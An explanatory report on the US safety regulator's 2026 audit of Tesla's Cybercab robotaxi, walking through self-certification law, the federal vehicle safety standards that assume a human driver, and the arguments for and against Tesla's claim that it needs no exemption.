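# The US safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals (2026)

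## What is the Cybercab, and how does a new car become legal in the United States?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric taxi that Tesla builds without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Software drives it. Tesla put the car into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. US law doesn't require a manufacturer to get government approval before putting a new model on the road, and Tesla had itself declared that the Cybercab meets the federal safety standards for new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces those standards, opened an investigation of that declaration the day service began. NHTSA is asking how Tesla concluded that a car with no brake pedal satisfies rules whose drafters assumed a human driver. The cars are carrying paying passengers during the investigation.

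### The car and its launch

The first Cybercab left Tesla's Texas factory in February 2026, according to *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026). It is a low, gold-coloured coupe, 69 inches wide and about 55 inches high, with doors that swing outward and upward. A large touchscreen sits in the middle of the dashboard. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the car has no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal, and passengers may take either seat.

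NHTSA's description is a little more guarded. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, the agency wrote that the vehicles lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". Tesla also qualifies its description in its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire and rescue crews, which describes a car "not typically equipped" with a wheel or pedals. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Rollout of Cybercab Is Marred by Regulatory Probe* reported that the Cybercabs Tesla uses for testing have steering wheels, while those in taxi service appear not to.

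An automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. NHTSA uses this term for hardware and software that together can do all of the driving, even if only under set conditions. Tesla rates the Cybercab at level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which means that no human has to stand ready to take over under those conditions. Eight exterior cameras supply images to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Unlike the robotaxis of Waymo, the market leader, the Cybercab has no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

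A passenger can request a stop but cannot drive the car, and the software controls the braking and steering during the stop. Touching "Pull Over" on the screen, or pressing a Stop button between the dome lights, makes the car look for a place at the roadside and stop as soon as it safely can. In imminent danger, a passenger can use the mechanical door release by pulling the door lever all the way up. The car then stops in its lane, though at highway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a crash.

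Tesla launched the Cybercab at a small, invitation-only event in Austin on the evening of Thursday, 3 September. Influencers and Tesla loyalists took the first rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026). Tesla said public rides would begin on Friday evening, but NHTSA dates the start of commercial deployment to Thursday.

Counts of the cars vary with what is being counted. NHTSA wrote of "a small number" in service, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), of "dozens" on the streets. Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs in Texas, but Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* pointed out that it was unclear how many of them were carrying passengers and how many were still test cars. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA did not explain the estimate, but Tesla had told the agency that it planned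 to add vehicles and locations gradually.

Most of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas are still Model Ys, ordinary SUVs with a steering wheel and pedals, and customers in Austin cannot specifically request a Cybercab. Tesla had run driverless Model Ys in Austin for months without raising the legal question posed by the Cybercab, its first car without these controls. The two cars differ legally because federal safety standards govern what a vehicle has and how it performs, and a Model Y keeps all its controls whether or not anyone uses them.

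### From a standard to a car on the road

The governing statute, which lawyers call the Safety Act, dates from 1966 and is now chapter 301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (U.S. Code, 2023) states that the law's purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. Section 30111 directs the Secretary of Transportation, for whom NHTSA acts, to issue safety standards. Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms".

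There are more than 60 Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), according to a notice on certification (NHTSA, 2020). Standards numbered in the 100s deal mostly with controls, brakes, lights, tires and mirrors, those in the 200s with protecting people in a crash, and those in the 300s with fuel systems and fire.

NHTSA must write its safety standards to be objective. Many set a required level of performance and a procedure for measuring it. FMVSS 302, on flammability, forbids interior materials that burn faster than 102 millimetres a minute, and it specifies the metal cabinet and sample size for the test, so anyone who follows the procedure should get the same result. Some standards also require a particular piece of equipment, such as a sun visor or a brake pedal, and the test is whether the car has it.

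Once a standard is in force, the manufacturer must determine for itself whether its car complies. NHTSA does not approve new models or test them before they go on sale. The manufacturer can run the test procedure in the standard, run a different test, use a computer simulation or rely on engineering analysis. NHTSA has allowed this choice since at least the early 1970s. If the agency decides to check a car, however, it will use the procedure in the standard, so a manufacturer that relies on another method risks having its car fail NHTSA's test.

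The manufacturer then self-certifies the car by permanently attaching a label to it, and so takes responsibility for the car's compliance with every applicable standard. The Cybercab's label is on the door pillar on the "driver's" side (the quotation marks are Tesla's).

The manufacturer may then put the car on the market, and NHTSA checks afterwards whether it meets the standards. The agency's compliance office has run a testing programme since 1968. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the office buys new cars from dealers, to get the same product as any customer, and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the agency questions the manufacturer, including about the basis for its certification, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the result. If it cannot, NHTSA pursues a recall, which manufacturers usually agree to without a formal order.

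Under European type approval, by contrast, officials must approve a car model before it goes on sale. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls the European system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify".

This routine does not work well for the Cybercab. The car is in commercial service but not yet on sale, as WardsAuto noted, so NHTSA cannot buy one from a dealer. Some of the agency's tests also require controls that the Cybercab lacks. For example, the electronic stability control test in FMVSS 126 uses a machine to turn the steering wheel in a precise pattern.

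NHTSA anticipated this difficulty in its 2020 notice and decided that a manufacturer may still certify such a car if the car performs as the standard requires and the manufacturer took reasonable care to establish this. The agency said it might then examine the basis for the certification by asking for documents, reviewing or repeating the company's tests, and applying its own engineering judgment. The Cybercab investigation, which the agency calls an audit query, is an examination of this kind. Its stated subject is "the process and technical data" on which Tesla relied.

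Regulators investigate only certifications that they believe might violate the rules, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). NHTSA likewise said, when announcing the case, that it investigates when certified vehicles "appear to not adhere" to the requirements. Opening the audit therefore shows that the agency has doubts, but it is not a finding that the car fails any standard.

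### The ban and the certificate

Two sections of the Safety Act make self-certification legally binding. Under one of them, Section 30112 of the U.S. Code, no one may manufacture for sale, sell, offer for sale, import or "introduce" in interstate commerce a new motor vehicle unless it complies with every applicable standard in force when it was built and carries a valid certification.

The law bans introducing noncompliant cars into interstate commerce as well as selling them, though people often describe it as only a ban on sales. The ban on introducing them matters for the Cybercab because Tesla has so far kept the cars and sold rides in them. Someone could argue that a taxi built in Texas and running only in Texas never enters interstate commerce, but Tesla's public position does not depend on that argument. The company told NHTSA that it had certified the cars, and it plans to deploy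 them in more places.

The ban has exceptions. One allows an established manufacturer to put an uncertified vehicle on public roads "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation", if it agrees not to sell the vehicle afterwards. Tesla had been testing Cybercabs in several US cities for months before it launched its taxi service in September. A commercial service is much harder to justify as "solely" testing, so after the launch the cars' legality depended on the certificate.

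The duty to certify comes from section 30115 of the U.S. Code, *Certification of compliance*, which also bars a person from issuing a certificate if, in exercising reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is "false or misleading in a material respect". A company that sincerely believed its certificate would therefore still break the rule if a reasonably careful company in its place would have found reason to know better. How much care is reasonable depends partly on resources. NHTSA has said that it might not expect as much of a small manufacturer as of a large one, but Tesla is unlikely to benefit from that leniency.

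Compliance and careful certification are separate duties, and a manufacturer can fail in just one of them. Suppose a company tests its brakes thoroughly, certifies the car, and later learns that faulty test equipment hid a shortfall. The car is noncompliant and the company must recall it, although its care may protect it from civil penalties. If a company instead certifies a car without doing any work to check it, and the car happens to meet every standard, the car complies but lacks a valid certification, and the company generally may not put it on the road. NHTSA can pursue either failure in the Cybercab's case. The audit is relevant to both because it covers Tesla's process as well as its data.

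### When a car needs an exemption

NHTSA said that Tesla had not requested an exemption by the eve of the launch. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had obtained one in July 2026 for its own vehicle without manual controls. This difference does not by itself show that Tesla skipped a compulsory step.

An exemption is temporary permission to build vehicles that do not meet a named standard. A manufacturer needs one only if its car would fail a standard that applies to it. The Safety Act does not require special permission for a car just because it is driverless or unusual. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla argues that the Cybercab already complies and so needs no exemption, which would also have limited how many it could build.

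The word "applicable" matters because a company can certify a car to all applicable standards after deciding that some standards, or some paragraphs of them, do not apply to it. NHTSA has said that it will consider how far Tesla's certification depended on such decisions. The word appears in the ban, in the certification duty and in Tesla's notice to NHTSA that the cars comply with all *applicable* standards. Reports of the case tend to omit it, and so describe a bigger claim than Tesla is known to have made. WardsAuto wrote that Tesla had certified compliance with "all FMVSS requirements", and even NHTSA, in one line of its announcement, referred to "all federal safety standards".

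If Tesla was right that the requirements it set aside do not apply to the Cybercab, and the car meets the rest, Tesla did not need an exemption. The Cybercab is noncompliant if even one of those requirements does apply and the car does not meet it, however well it drives.

FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, requires brakes that the driver operates with a foot control. NHTSA had already said in the 2020 notice that a manufacturer could not certify a car without a brake pedal, and would have to seek an exemption unless the agency first changed the rule. When it announced the Cybercab investigation, NHTSA said that it was working on changes to this rule and several others, and that the existing standards "remain in force" until it finished.

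## Which safety standards does a car without driver controls run into?

The Cybercab's most obvious conflict with the federal standards is its missing brake pedal, but several other standards also assume a human driver. Their effect depends on their wording. Some clauses require a part in every car, while others regulate a part only if the car has one, so a manufacturer can leave it out. Many require something to be visible to the driver or within the driver's reach, and it is unclear what they mean for a car without a driver.

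The Cybercab has no driver in the regulatory sense. NHTSA (2022) notes that the definition of "driver" in its regulations clearly indicates an occupant, and the definition places that occupant at the steering control. Software is not an occupant, and nobody in a Cybercab sits at a steering control. Lawyers can therefore argue either that a clause about the driver does not apply to the car or that the car can never satisfy it.

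### Brakes: FMVSS 135

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1995) created FMVSS 135 to replace an older brake standard for passenger cars. The current text is *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The standard's stated purpose is safe braking in normal and emergency conditions, with no mention of a driver. FMVSS 135 applies to all passenger cars built since September 2000, with no exception for automated ones.

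A car without driver controls can meet much of the brake standard without difficulty. The standard requires service brakes, which slow the car in ordinary driving, on all wheels, and they must adjust themselves for wear. It also requires a friction parking brake that stays engaged mechanically. The manufacturer must provide either a warning of worn linings at the driver's position or a way to inspect the linings from outside or underneath the car, and the second option needs no driver. The standard also forbids any control that switches off antilock brakes, so a car without controls complies automatically.

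The first conflict is with paragraph S5.3.1, which requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". The sentence sets no conditions and does not mention a driver. The next paragraph begins "For vehicles equipped with ABS", so the drafters knew how to limit a rule to cars with a particular feature, but they did not do so for the pedal. Anyone who argues that the requirement does not apply when nobody is driving has to rely on the standard's purpose or its other paragraphs.

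The Cybercab's Stop button does not meet the requirement for a foot control because a passenger presses it by hand. Tesla could add a redundant brake pedal, which might satisfy the standard's wording because the standard does not define "foot control" or specify whose foot must operate it. But the pedal would also let a passenger brake a moving taxi.

The road tests depend on the pedal too. Under S6.5.1, a car must meet all the service-brake performance requirements "solely by use of the service brake control". The standard defines stopping distance as starting at the point where someone applies force to that control.

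In the basic test, called cold effectiveness, testers warm the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C, bring the car to 100 km/h, shift to neutral and brake as hard as they can without locking a wheel for more than a tenth of a second. They make six stops at full load and six lightly loaded, pressing the pedal with a force of between 65 and 500 newtons (about 15 to 112 pounds). The car passes at each load if at least one of the six stops takes no more than 70 metres. For a car that cannot reach 100 km/h, the limit in metres is

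S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

where V is the test speed in km/h. The first term equals the distance a car covers in 0.36 seconds at its starting speed, which leaves time for the brakes to take hold. The second is the distance it needs to stop at a steady 6.4 metres per second squared, roughly two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 km/h the terms come to 10 and 60 metres.

That calculation does not depend on a human foot, so engineers testing a Cybercab could start measuring when the software sends its braking command and compare the result with the same 70 metres. The force limits are harder to apply to a car without a pedal. The upper limit ensures that a person of ordinary strength can stop the car, which is not a concern when an electric signal applies the brakes.

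Other tests use pedal force to compare braking performance. To find out whether hot brakes fade, testers slow the car 15 times in quick succession, normally from 120 to 60 km/h, and then stop it from 100 km/h. On the first hot stop they may press no harder, on average, than they did on the best cold stop at full load, and the car must still achieve at least 60% of the earlier deceleration. Limiting pedal force shows how much the heat has weakened the brakes. A car without a pedal would need a substitute measure, perhaps the same electronic command for both stops, but the standard does not provide one.

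NHTSA has adapted the standard to electric brakes, but those provisions are still written for cars with a pedal. In one test, engineers disable a brake circuit and check that the car can stop from 100 km/h within 168 metres. If the brakes work by electric signal, they may cut any single circuit that carries the signal "between the brake pedal and some or all of the foundation brakes", which are the brakes at the wheels. Regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car and recharges the battery, counts as part of the service brakes only if applying the service brake control activates it. Read literally, this means regenerative braking would not count in a car with no such control, so testers would switch it off and measure only the friction brakes.

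Two other requirements are less clear-cut. A brake warning light must be "in front of and in clear view of the driver". The Cybercab has no driver, though its central screen could show the required words to passengers. The parking brake needs a control, worked by hand or foot, that is independent of the service brake control, and the brake must hold a fully loaded car on a 20% slope for five minutes, facing uphill and downhill. A driverless car can meet the holding requirement, but it is debatable whether a software command counts as a control.

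The missing tests are a smaller problem for Tesla than the missing pedal, because a manufacturer can certify a car without using the official test. A substitute test can show how far a Cybercab travels before it stops, but the car would still lack the required foot control. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed separate brake requirements for automated vehicles without manual controls (Shete, 2026, *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation*).

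### Mirrors and the rear view: FMVSS 111

FMVSS 111 is meant to reduce the deaths and injuries that occur when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear, according to the eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*. Its requirements, however, are for equipment, including an outside mirror on the driver's side and, in the standard's words, "Each passenger car shall have an inside rearview mirror".

The inside mirror must give a view at least 20 degrees wide that includes the road from no more than 61 metres behind the car to the horizon. The outside mirror must show the road beside and behind the car from a line 10.7 metres behind the driver's eyes, and the driver must be able to adjust it from the seat. A passenger-side mirror is required only if the inside mirror's view is too narrow, but a car with no inside mirror is unlikely to qualify for that exemption. Classifying the Cybercab as a light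 truck or multipurpose vehicle would not help, because the alternative arrangement for those vehicles also consists of mirrors.

Mirrors, unlike a working brake pedal, would be easy to add without giving passengers any control over the car. Testers could check the view without a real driver, because FMVSS 111 lets them use a nominal eye position suited to a large man. But the mirrors would serve no purpose, since the Cybercab's software uses cameras. Tesla can therefore argue that the standard is meant to protect a driver's view, and the Cybercab has no driver. However, the standard applies to "each passenger car", which includes cars that drive themselves.

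The standard also requires a rearview image, which most cars provide with a backup camera and a dashboard screen. The image must appear within two seconds after the car goes into reverse and show a set of test objects placed behind it. The definition refers to an image provided "to the vehicle operator", a term FMVSS 111 does not define. A Cybercab could show the image on its touchscreen, but Tesla would have to argue that a passenger looking at it is enough. Tesla could instead argue that the software is the operator, since it receives the camera images. That reading fits poorly with the rest of the text, which requires the car to "display" the image and sets its minimum size by the angle it takes up in a viewer's field of view.

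### Lights and signals: FMVSS 108

Most of FMVSS 108 covers light that other road users see. It sets the number, colour, position and brightness of headlamps, brake lights, turn signals and reflectors. A driverless car needs these as much as any other car and can meet the requirements in the same way.

The Cybercab conflicts with the federal requirements for turn signal controls. Under the text in the eCFR, the turn signal operating unit on a passenger car less than 2,032 millimetres wide must be "self-canceling by steering wheel rotation", and a person must also be able to cancel the signal with a manual control. The Cybercab is within the width limit at 69 inches, or about 1,750 millimetres, but has no steering wheel, although its software can switch the signal off after a turn.

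The answer may depend on whether the Cybercab has a "turn signal operating unit". If the term means the stalk or switch that a driver uses, Tesla can argue that it installed none and that the clause regulates only units that a manufacturer installs. A neighbouring clause on dashboard indicators covers "each vehicle equipped with a turn signal operating unit", which suggests that some vehicles may not have one. But if the term covers whatever turns the signals on and off, the software is such a unit, and it fails the requirement. The phrase "installed on" also doesn't expressly exempt cars without the unit, because it may assume that every car has one.

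The rule on headlamp beams is stricter. Each vehicle must let the driver switch between low and high beams "by a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot". The standard permits automatic switching only if the car also has a convenient manual override, which must still work if the automatic part fails. Tesla could put a beam switch on the touchscreen, within a passenger's reach, but a passenger is not a driver and may not know when to dim the lights.

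The car must also have an indicator, "plainly visible to drivers of all heights", that shows when the high beams are on. Hazard lights need a switch that works independently of the ignition. The screen could probably display the indicator, and a separate button could serve as the switch, but it would still be unclear who counts as the driver.

### Windshields, gears and stability

FMVSS 103 and 104 require specific equipment, but a car can have that equipment without having a driver. *Standard No. 103; Windshield defrosting and defogging systems*, published by FindLaw, requires every vehicle to have a system for defrosting and defogging the windshield. An NHTSA laboratory test procedure explains that FMVSS 104 requires each vehicle to have power-driven wipers with at least two speeds. FMVSS 104 also sets the driver's eye reference points used in FMVSS 111, and a tester can locate these points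 relative to a Cybercab's left seat.

Ordinary wipers and a defroster would therefore let Tesla meet both FMVSS 103 and 104, even if a clear windshield did not help the software. A company that wants to leave the equipment out needs relief from the standards. Zoox asked for relief from parts of both, and from parts of FMVSS 108, 111, 135, 201, 205 and 208, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) proposes to stop applying the two standards' requirements to automated vehicles without manual controls.

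FMVSS 102 covers gear selection. In the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the required information about an automatic transmission must appear "in view of the driver". The shift pattern of a manual gearbox must be displayed only "when a driver is present in the driver's seating position", so that requirement plainly doesn't apply when the seat is empty. The clause on automatics has no such condition, though a screen that shows the gear to both passengers would come close to meeting it.

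FMVSS 101 governs the position, labelling and lighting of controls and displays. It applies to the listed items a manufacturer fits and does not itself require a steering wheel or pedals. If the Cybercab has a listed control or warning light, Tesla must still explain how the car meets the requirements about what a driver can reach and see.

FMVSS 114, the standard on theft and rollaway, requires that the service brake be "depressed" before a car with an automatic transmission and a "park" position can shift out of park. This stops a person from setting the car in motion by accident. Software can achieve the same result by applying the brakes before it shifts out of park, but the word "depressed" doesn't fit an electronic command well. Tesla might also argue that the Cybercab's electric drive has no transmission of the kind the rule describes.

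FMVSS 126 requires electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The system must be able to monitor the driver's steering and compare the car's motion with the path the driver intends. The official test turns the steering wheel in a set pattern and measures how quickly the car stops rotating afterward. Engineers could take the same measurements on the Cybercab by sending an equivalent pattern directly to its steering motors. But to meet the requirement to monitor the driver's steering, Tesla would have to treat the software's steering commands as the driver's.

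### Why crash protection is different

NHTSA has already amended one group of standards, the 200-series on crash protection, for cars like the Cybercab. The changes, set out in *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), took effect in September 2022. Until then, terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" had made it unclear how to apply the standards to a car that had neither. The problem was worst in FMVSS 208, which covers seat belts and air bags, because many of its requirements and test procedures referred to the driver's seating position.

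The agency defines a driver's seat as one with immediate access to "manually operated driving controls", and all other seats as passenger seats. These are controls that an occupant uses for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the car's steering or speed, and they must be where an occupant can use them. Both of the Cybercab's seats are therefore passenger seats. A passenger can use the touchscreen to request a stop but not to steer or brake, so it does not count as a driving control.

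In a car without driver controls, the left front seat must give its occupant the same protection the standards already required for the right front seat, and testers mirror the right-side procedures on the left. NHTSA described this as making the driver's seat requirements an "if-equipped" requirement. FMVSS 203 and 204, which protect a driver from the steering column in a crash, do not apply to a car without one. FMVSS 201, on impacts with the interior, became stricter for such a car because its impact test had excluded the part of the instrument panel around the steering wheel, and that exclusion doesn't apply without a wheel.

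NHTSA estimated that omitting the steering controls would save a manufacturer about $995 per vehicle, after the cost of better protection in the left seat. The rule covers only cars with conventional, forward-facing front seats, which the Cybercab has.

In this rulemaking, Tesla argued that the definitions should allow for controls that are removable or locked, and for steering from a phone or tablet inside the vehicle. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted the definition of a driver's seat to refer to controls "permanently attached to the vehicle in a fixed location". NHTSA adopted neither suggestion. It said it meant the definition to cover traditional driving controls, and that the words "used by an occupant" excluded controls for remote operation.

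NHTSA did not change the requirements for brakes, mirrors and lights because it had limited the rule to the 200 series of standards, which covers crash protection. It also declined to change the definition of "driver". The word appears throughout the standards, and the agency did not want to redefine it before studying the effect on those outside the 200 series. The crash rules did not require it to decide what a driver is, and it thought a better time might come if it later defined "automated driving system". It put off most changes to warning lights because they would also affect standards outside the 200 series.

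Crash protection was also easier to deal with. A passenger needs an air bag no matter who or what is driving, so NHTSA could copy its existing passenger requirements from one side of the car to the other. It had no equivalent requirements to copy for brake pedals and rearview mirrors, which only a driver uses.

The rule's cost analysis states that the rule "will eliminate the need" to install redundant manual controls "to comply with FMVSS". Tesla could quote those words in its own defence, but NHTSA wrote in a footnote to the same document that further changes, for example to the 100-series standards, would "likely be necessary" before a company could build a vehicle without manual controls for sale, unless it obtained an exemption.

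NHTSA made the same point to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The institute feared that the rule would allow automated cars onto the market before their driving was regulated. NHTSA replied that the rule alone did not do this, and that an automated vehicle might still need an exemption because the other standards had not changed. The agency said only "likely" and "might", and did not specify which clauses would require an exemption, so Tesla has some room to argue that the Cybercab does not need one.

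### Sorting the standards

Tesla has not published a list of the standards it met and those it judged inapplicable. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla's entire reply to NHTSA is confidential. The groups in the table are therefore based on the standards' wording, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA has endorsed them. A standard can appear in more than one group because a car must meet each applicable clause. "Can plainly meet" means that the lack of driver controls is no obstacle, not that anyone has shown that the Cybercab passes.

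| Group | Standard and subject | What the wording demands | Position of a car without driver controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can plainly meet | FMVSS 103 and 104: defrosting, wipers | Parts in every vehicle | Can carry ordinary equipment |
| Can plainly meet | FMVSS 108: exterior lamps and reflectors | Parts with set positions and brightness | Same as any other car |
| Can plainly meet | FMVSS 135: brakes on all wheels, wear adjustment | Parts and functions independent of a driver | Same as any other car |
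| Can plainly meet | FMVSS 201, 208, 214 and 226: crash protection | Passenger-seat protection on both sides | The 2022 rule provides for it |
| Does not apply | FMVSS 203 and 204: steering column in a crash | Protection from a steering column | Has no column |
| Open to argument | FMVSS 101 and 102: controls, displays, gear information | Items within a driver's reach or view | A screen can inform passengers, but there is no driver |
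| Open to argument | FMVSS 108: turn signal cancelling | An operating unit that a steering wheel cancels | Depends on whether software is an "operating unit" |
| Open to argument | FMVSS 108: beam switch and indicator | A switch for the driver's hand or foot, and an indicator the driver can see | A touchscreen could offer both to a passenger |
| Open to argument | FMVSS 111: rearview image | An image displayed to the "vehicle operator" | A screen could show it, but the operator's identity is unclear |
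| Open to argument | FMVSS 114: rollaway prevention | Someone must depress the brake before the car leaves park | Software can apply the brake first |
| Open to argument | FMVSS 126: stability control | A system that monitors the driver's steering, and a steering-wheel test | Can show the same performance by electronic command |
| Open to argument | FMVSS 135: warning light, parking brake control | A light in the driver's view, and a hand or foot control | A screen or button might serve |
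| Wording seems to rule it out | FMVSS 111: inside and driver's-side mirrors | Mirrors on every passenger car | Has none, though Tesla could add them |
| Wording seems to rule it out | FMVSS 135: service brake control | A foot control, and performance achieved solely through the service brake control | Has no pedal, however well it stops |

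## On what grounds could Tesla say that it needs no exemption?

Tesla says publicly that the Cybercab complies with every applicable standard and therefore needs no exemption. It has not published its reasons, and the public version of its answer to NHTSA's 21 questions contains no information, as Rivers reported.

Tesla could make three arguments. The first is that a rule about a control does not apply to a car without that control. The second is that the software is the driver and does whatever the rules require of a driver. The third is that the car met the rules with temporary controls, which Tesla then removed. Much of the material for judging these arguments comes from a letter that NHTSA sent to Google in 2016 about a very similar car.

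### What Tesla said before the launch

The Cybercab that Tesla unveiled in October 2024 had no driver controls or side mirrors. According to a timeline in Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way*, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in October 2025 that the car might need a steering wheel and pedals under current US safety rules. On 6 November Elon Musk, the chief executive, contradicted her and said that it would have no manual controls. NHTSA confirmed the same month that Tesla had not applied for an exemption.

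NHTSA could cite Denholm's remark as a sign that Tesla had reason to know its certificate was false. But the remark is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers and lawyers had concluded by the time they certified the car.

In April 2026 the factory began producing Cybercabs without steering wheels. Joe Tegtmeyer, an observer of the Texas plant, counted 14 of them in the outbound lot, according to a post of his that Teslarati reproduced. That month Tesla answered the question of whether the car needed an exemption with one word, "No", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

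Tesla North said that Tesla had designed the Cybercab to comply with updated standards that allow for autonomous vehicles, but NHTSA had updated only the crash-protection standards in this way, in 2022. In April 2026 the agency had not yet proposed its change to the brake-control rule, and in September it was still working on the brake-control and mirror rules.

Tesla's last known statement before the investigation was its notice that it had certified the cars to all applicable standards. When NHTSA opened the case, it summarised the notice in one sentence that gave Tesla's conclusion but no reasoning.

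As far as the published record shows, Tesla has made none of the three arguments in public. Gear Live (2026) attributed the first to Tesla, that a brake-pedal rule cannot bind a car with no brake pedal, but did not quote the company making it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, presented much the same argument as Tesla's "likely defense", inferring it from one of NHTSA's questions. The argument about temporary controls is also an inference from the agency's questions. The idea that software can be the driver comes from Google's correspondence with NHTSA.

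### A rule about a part the car does not have

The first argument rests on the word "applicable" in the Safety Act, which requires a car to meet the standards that apply to it. On this view, a clause about how a certain control must work does not apply to a car without that control.

This reasoning is sound for some clauses. The standards on steering columns do not apply to a car without one. NHTSA (2016) agreed with Google that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel, so its absence is not in itself a violation.

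FMVSS 124, on accelerator controls, is less clear-cut. It requires an engine's throttle to return to idle within a set time when the driver stops pressing the accelerator, and it defines the accelerator control system by its response to a "driver-operated control". Tesla can argue that a car without an accelerator pedal has no such system. NHTSA did not take that view when Google raised the standard. It treated the software as the driver, said it would have to work out what "removing" force from the control meant for a computer, and suggested that Google might ask for an exemption in the meantime.

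The argument is much weaker for a clause that requires the part itself. FMVSS 135 unconditionally requires a foot control for the brakes. If leaving out a required part made the requirement inapplicable, a manufacturer could sell a car without seat belts by claiming that the seat belt rules apply only to cars that have them.

Tesla's best answer is to limit its argument to parts that serve only a human driver. A requirement would then apply only if it still had a purpose without one. The seat belt rules would still apply because seat belts protect passengers no matter who or what is driving, but the gear display rule would not, because nobody in a Cybercab needs to know which gear it is in.

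NHTSA has accepted part of this reasoning in proposed rules. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* proposes to stop requiring the gear display in automated vehicles without manual controls, on the ground that the display does not meet the same safety need there. The June 2026 proposal on brakes would likewise drop the requirement for a hand or foot control in vehicles that will never have a human driver, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

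Those proposals support Tesla's argument about the purpose of the rules but weaken its argument about their present legal effect. In the FMVSS 102 notice, NHTSA proposed to "except" these vehicles from the display requirement, and a vehicle needs an exception only if the requirement applies to it. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule just to clarify its meaning, as NHTSA partly did with the crash standards in 2022. That reply is plausible for a clause about what "the driver" must see, but it is hard to apply to the foot-control requirement, whose text leaves little doubt.

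Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, made a version of this argument in November 2015, when it asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car that only a computer could drive. It suggested, among other things, that the agency treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car and any provision that mentioned a driver as inapplicable. Google also asked NHTSA not to apply the rules on brake controls, arguing that its system would do all the braking and that a passenger who intervened could make things worse.

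NHTSA did not adopt either suggestion. The main reason it gave was that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot change a provision's clear language, even where the change would be good policy. To change the language, NHTSA has to propose an amendment and take public comments.

NHTSA told Google that the absence of a human driver might make some requirements unnecessary, including those for the brake warning light, the tire-pressure warning and the driver's view in the mirrors, but that Google had not yet shown this. Tesla could say that it has now done so. For most of these requirements, however, NHTSA pointed to an amendment or an exemption as the next step, and it did not tell Google to decide for itself that a requirement was unnecessary and then certify the car.

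Whether a brake pedal still serves a purpose is also disputed. In a footnote, NHTSA suggested that Google might reconsider its view that nobody would ever need a pedal and that leaving it out carried no risk. A pedal would let a passenger in a Cybercab brake if the software failed. But Google was concerned that passengers could override the software's good decisions, and which risk is greater depends on how often each kind of failure happens. The wording of FMVSS 135 does not let the manufacturer make that judgment.

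NHTSA addressed the general argument in its 2020 notice on certification, writing that its position "does not render any FMVSS inapplicable to ADS vehicles". Tesla can fairly say that this sentence describes the effect of the notice and is not a ruling on every clause of every standard. Zoox made a similar claim for its own vehicle in 2022 but later petitioned for an exemption from parts of eight standards (NHTSA, 2026), so its case did not settle the matter either.

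### The software as the driver

The second argument is that the rules about drivers apply to the Cybercab, but its driver is the software. A warning that must be visible to the driver can then be sent to the software as data, and a control that the driver must be able to operate can be an electronic command.

This argument has better support than the first because NHTSA endorsed its premise. Nobody in Google's car could fit the regulatory definition of a driver, so NHTSA treated the software as the driver because it was what actually drove the car. NHTSA applied this reading to Google's design throughout the letter. One odd but harmless result was that NHTSA agreed the software did not need the driver's seat that FMVSS 207 requires.

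After naming the software as the driver, NHTSA still had to decide whether the car complied. It asked whether the software could do what each clause requires, and whether the agency could check that it did. Google's car had problems on both points.

NHTSA agreed that the software could be the driver for purposes of FMVSS 135, and it said it understood Google's assertion that the car would stop as well as the standard requires. But the software had no feet and the car had no foot control, so the design "would not comply" with the clause on brake controls as written. NHTSA told Google that the agency would need to amend the standard and that Google could seek an exemption until then.

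The turn signals failed for a narrower reason. Google explained that its signals cancelled themselves according to the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the front wheels. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel is linked to the same rack. NHTSA agreed that this was consistent with the rule's purpose. But the rule also requires a manual control for cancelling the signal, and Google's car had none.

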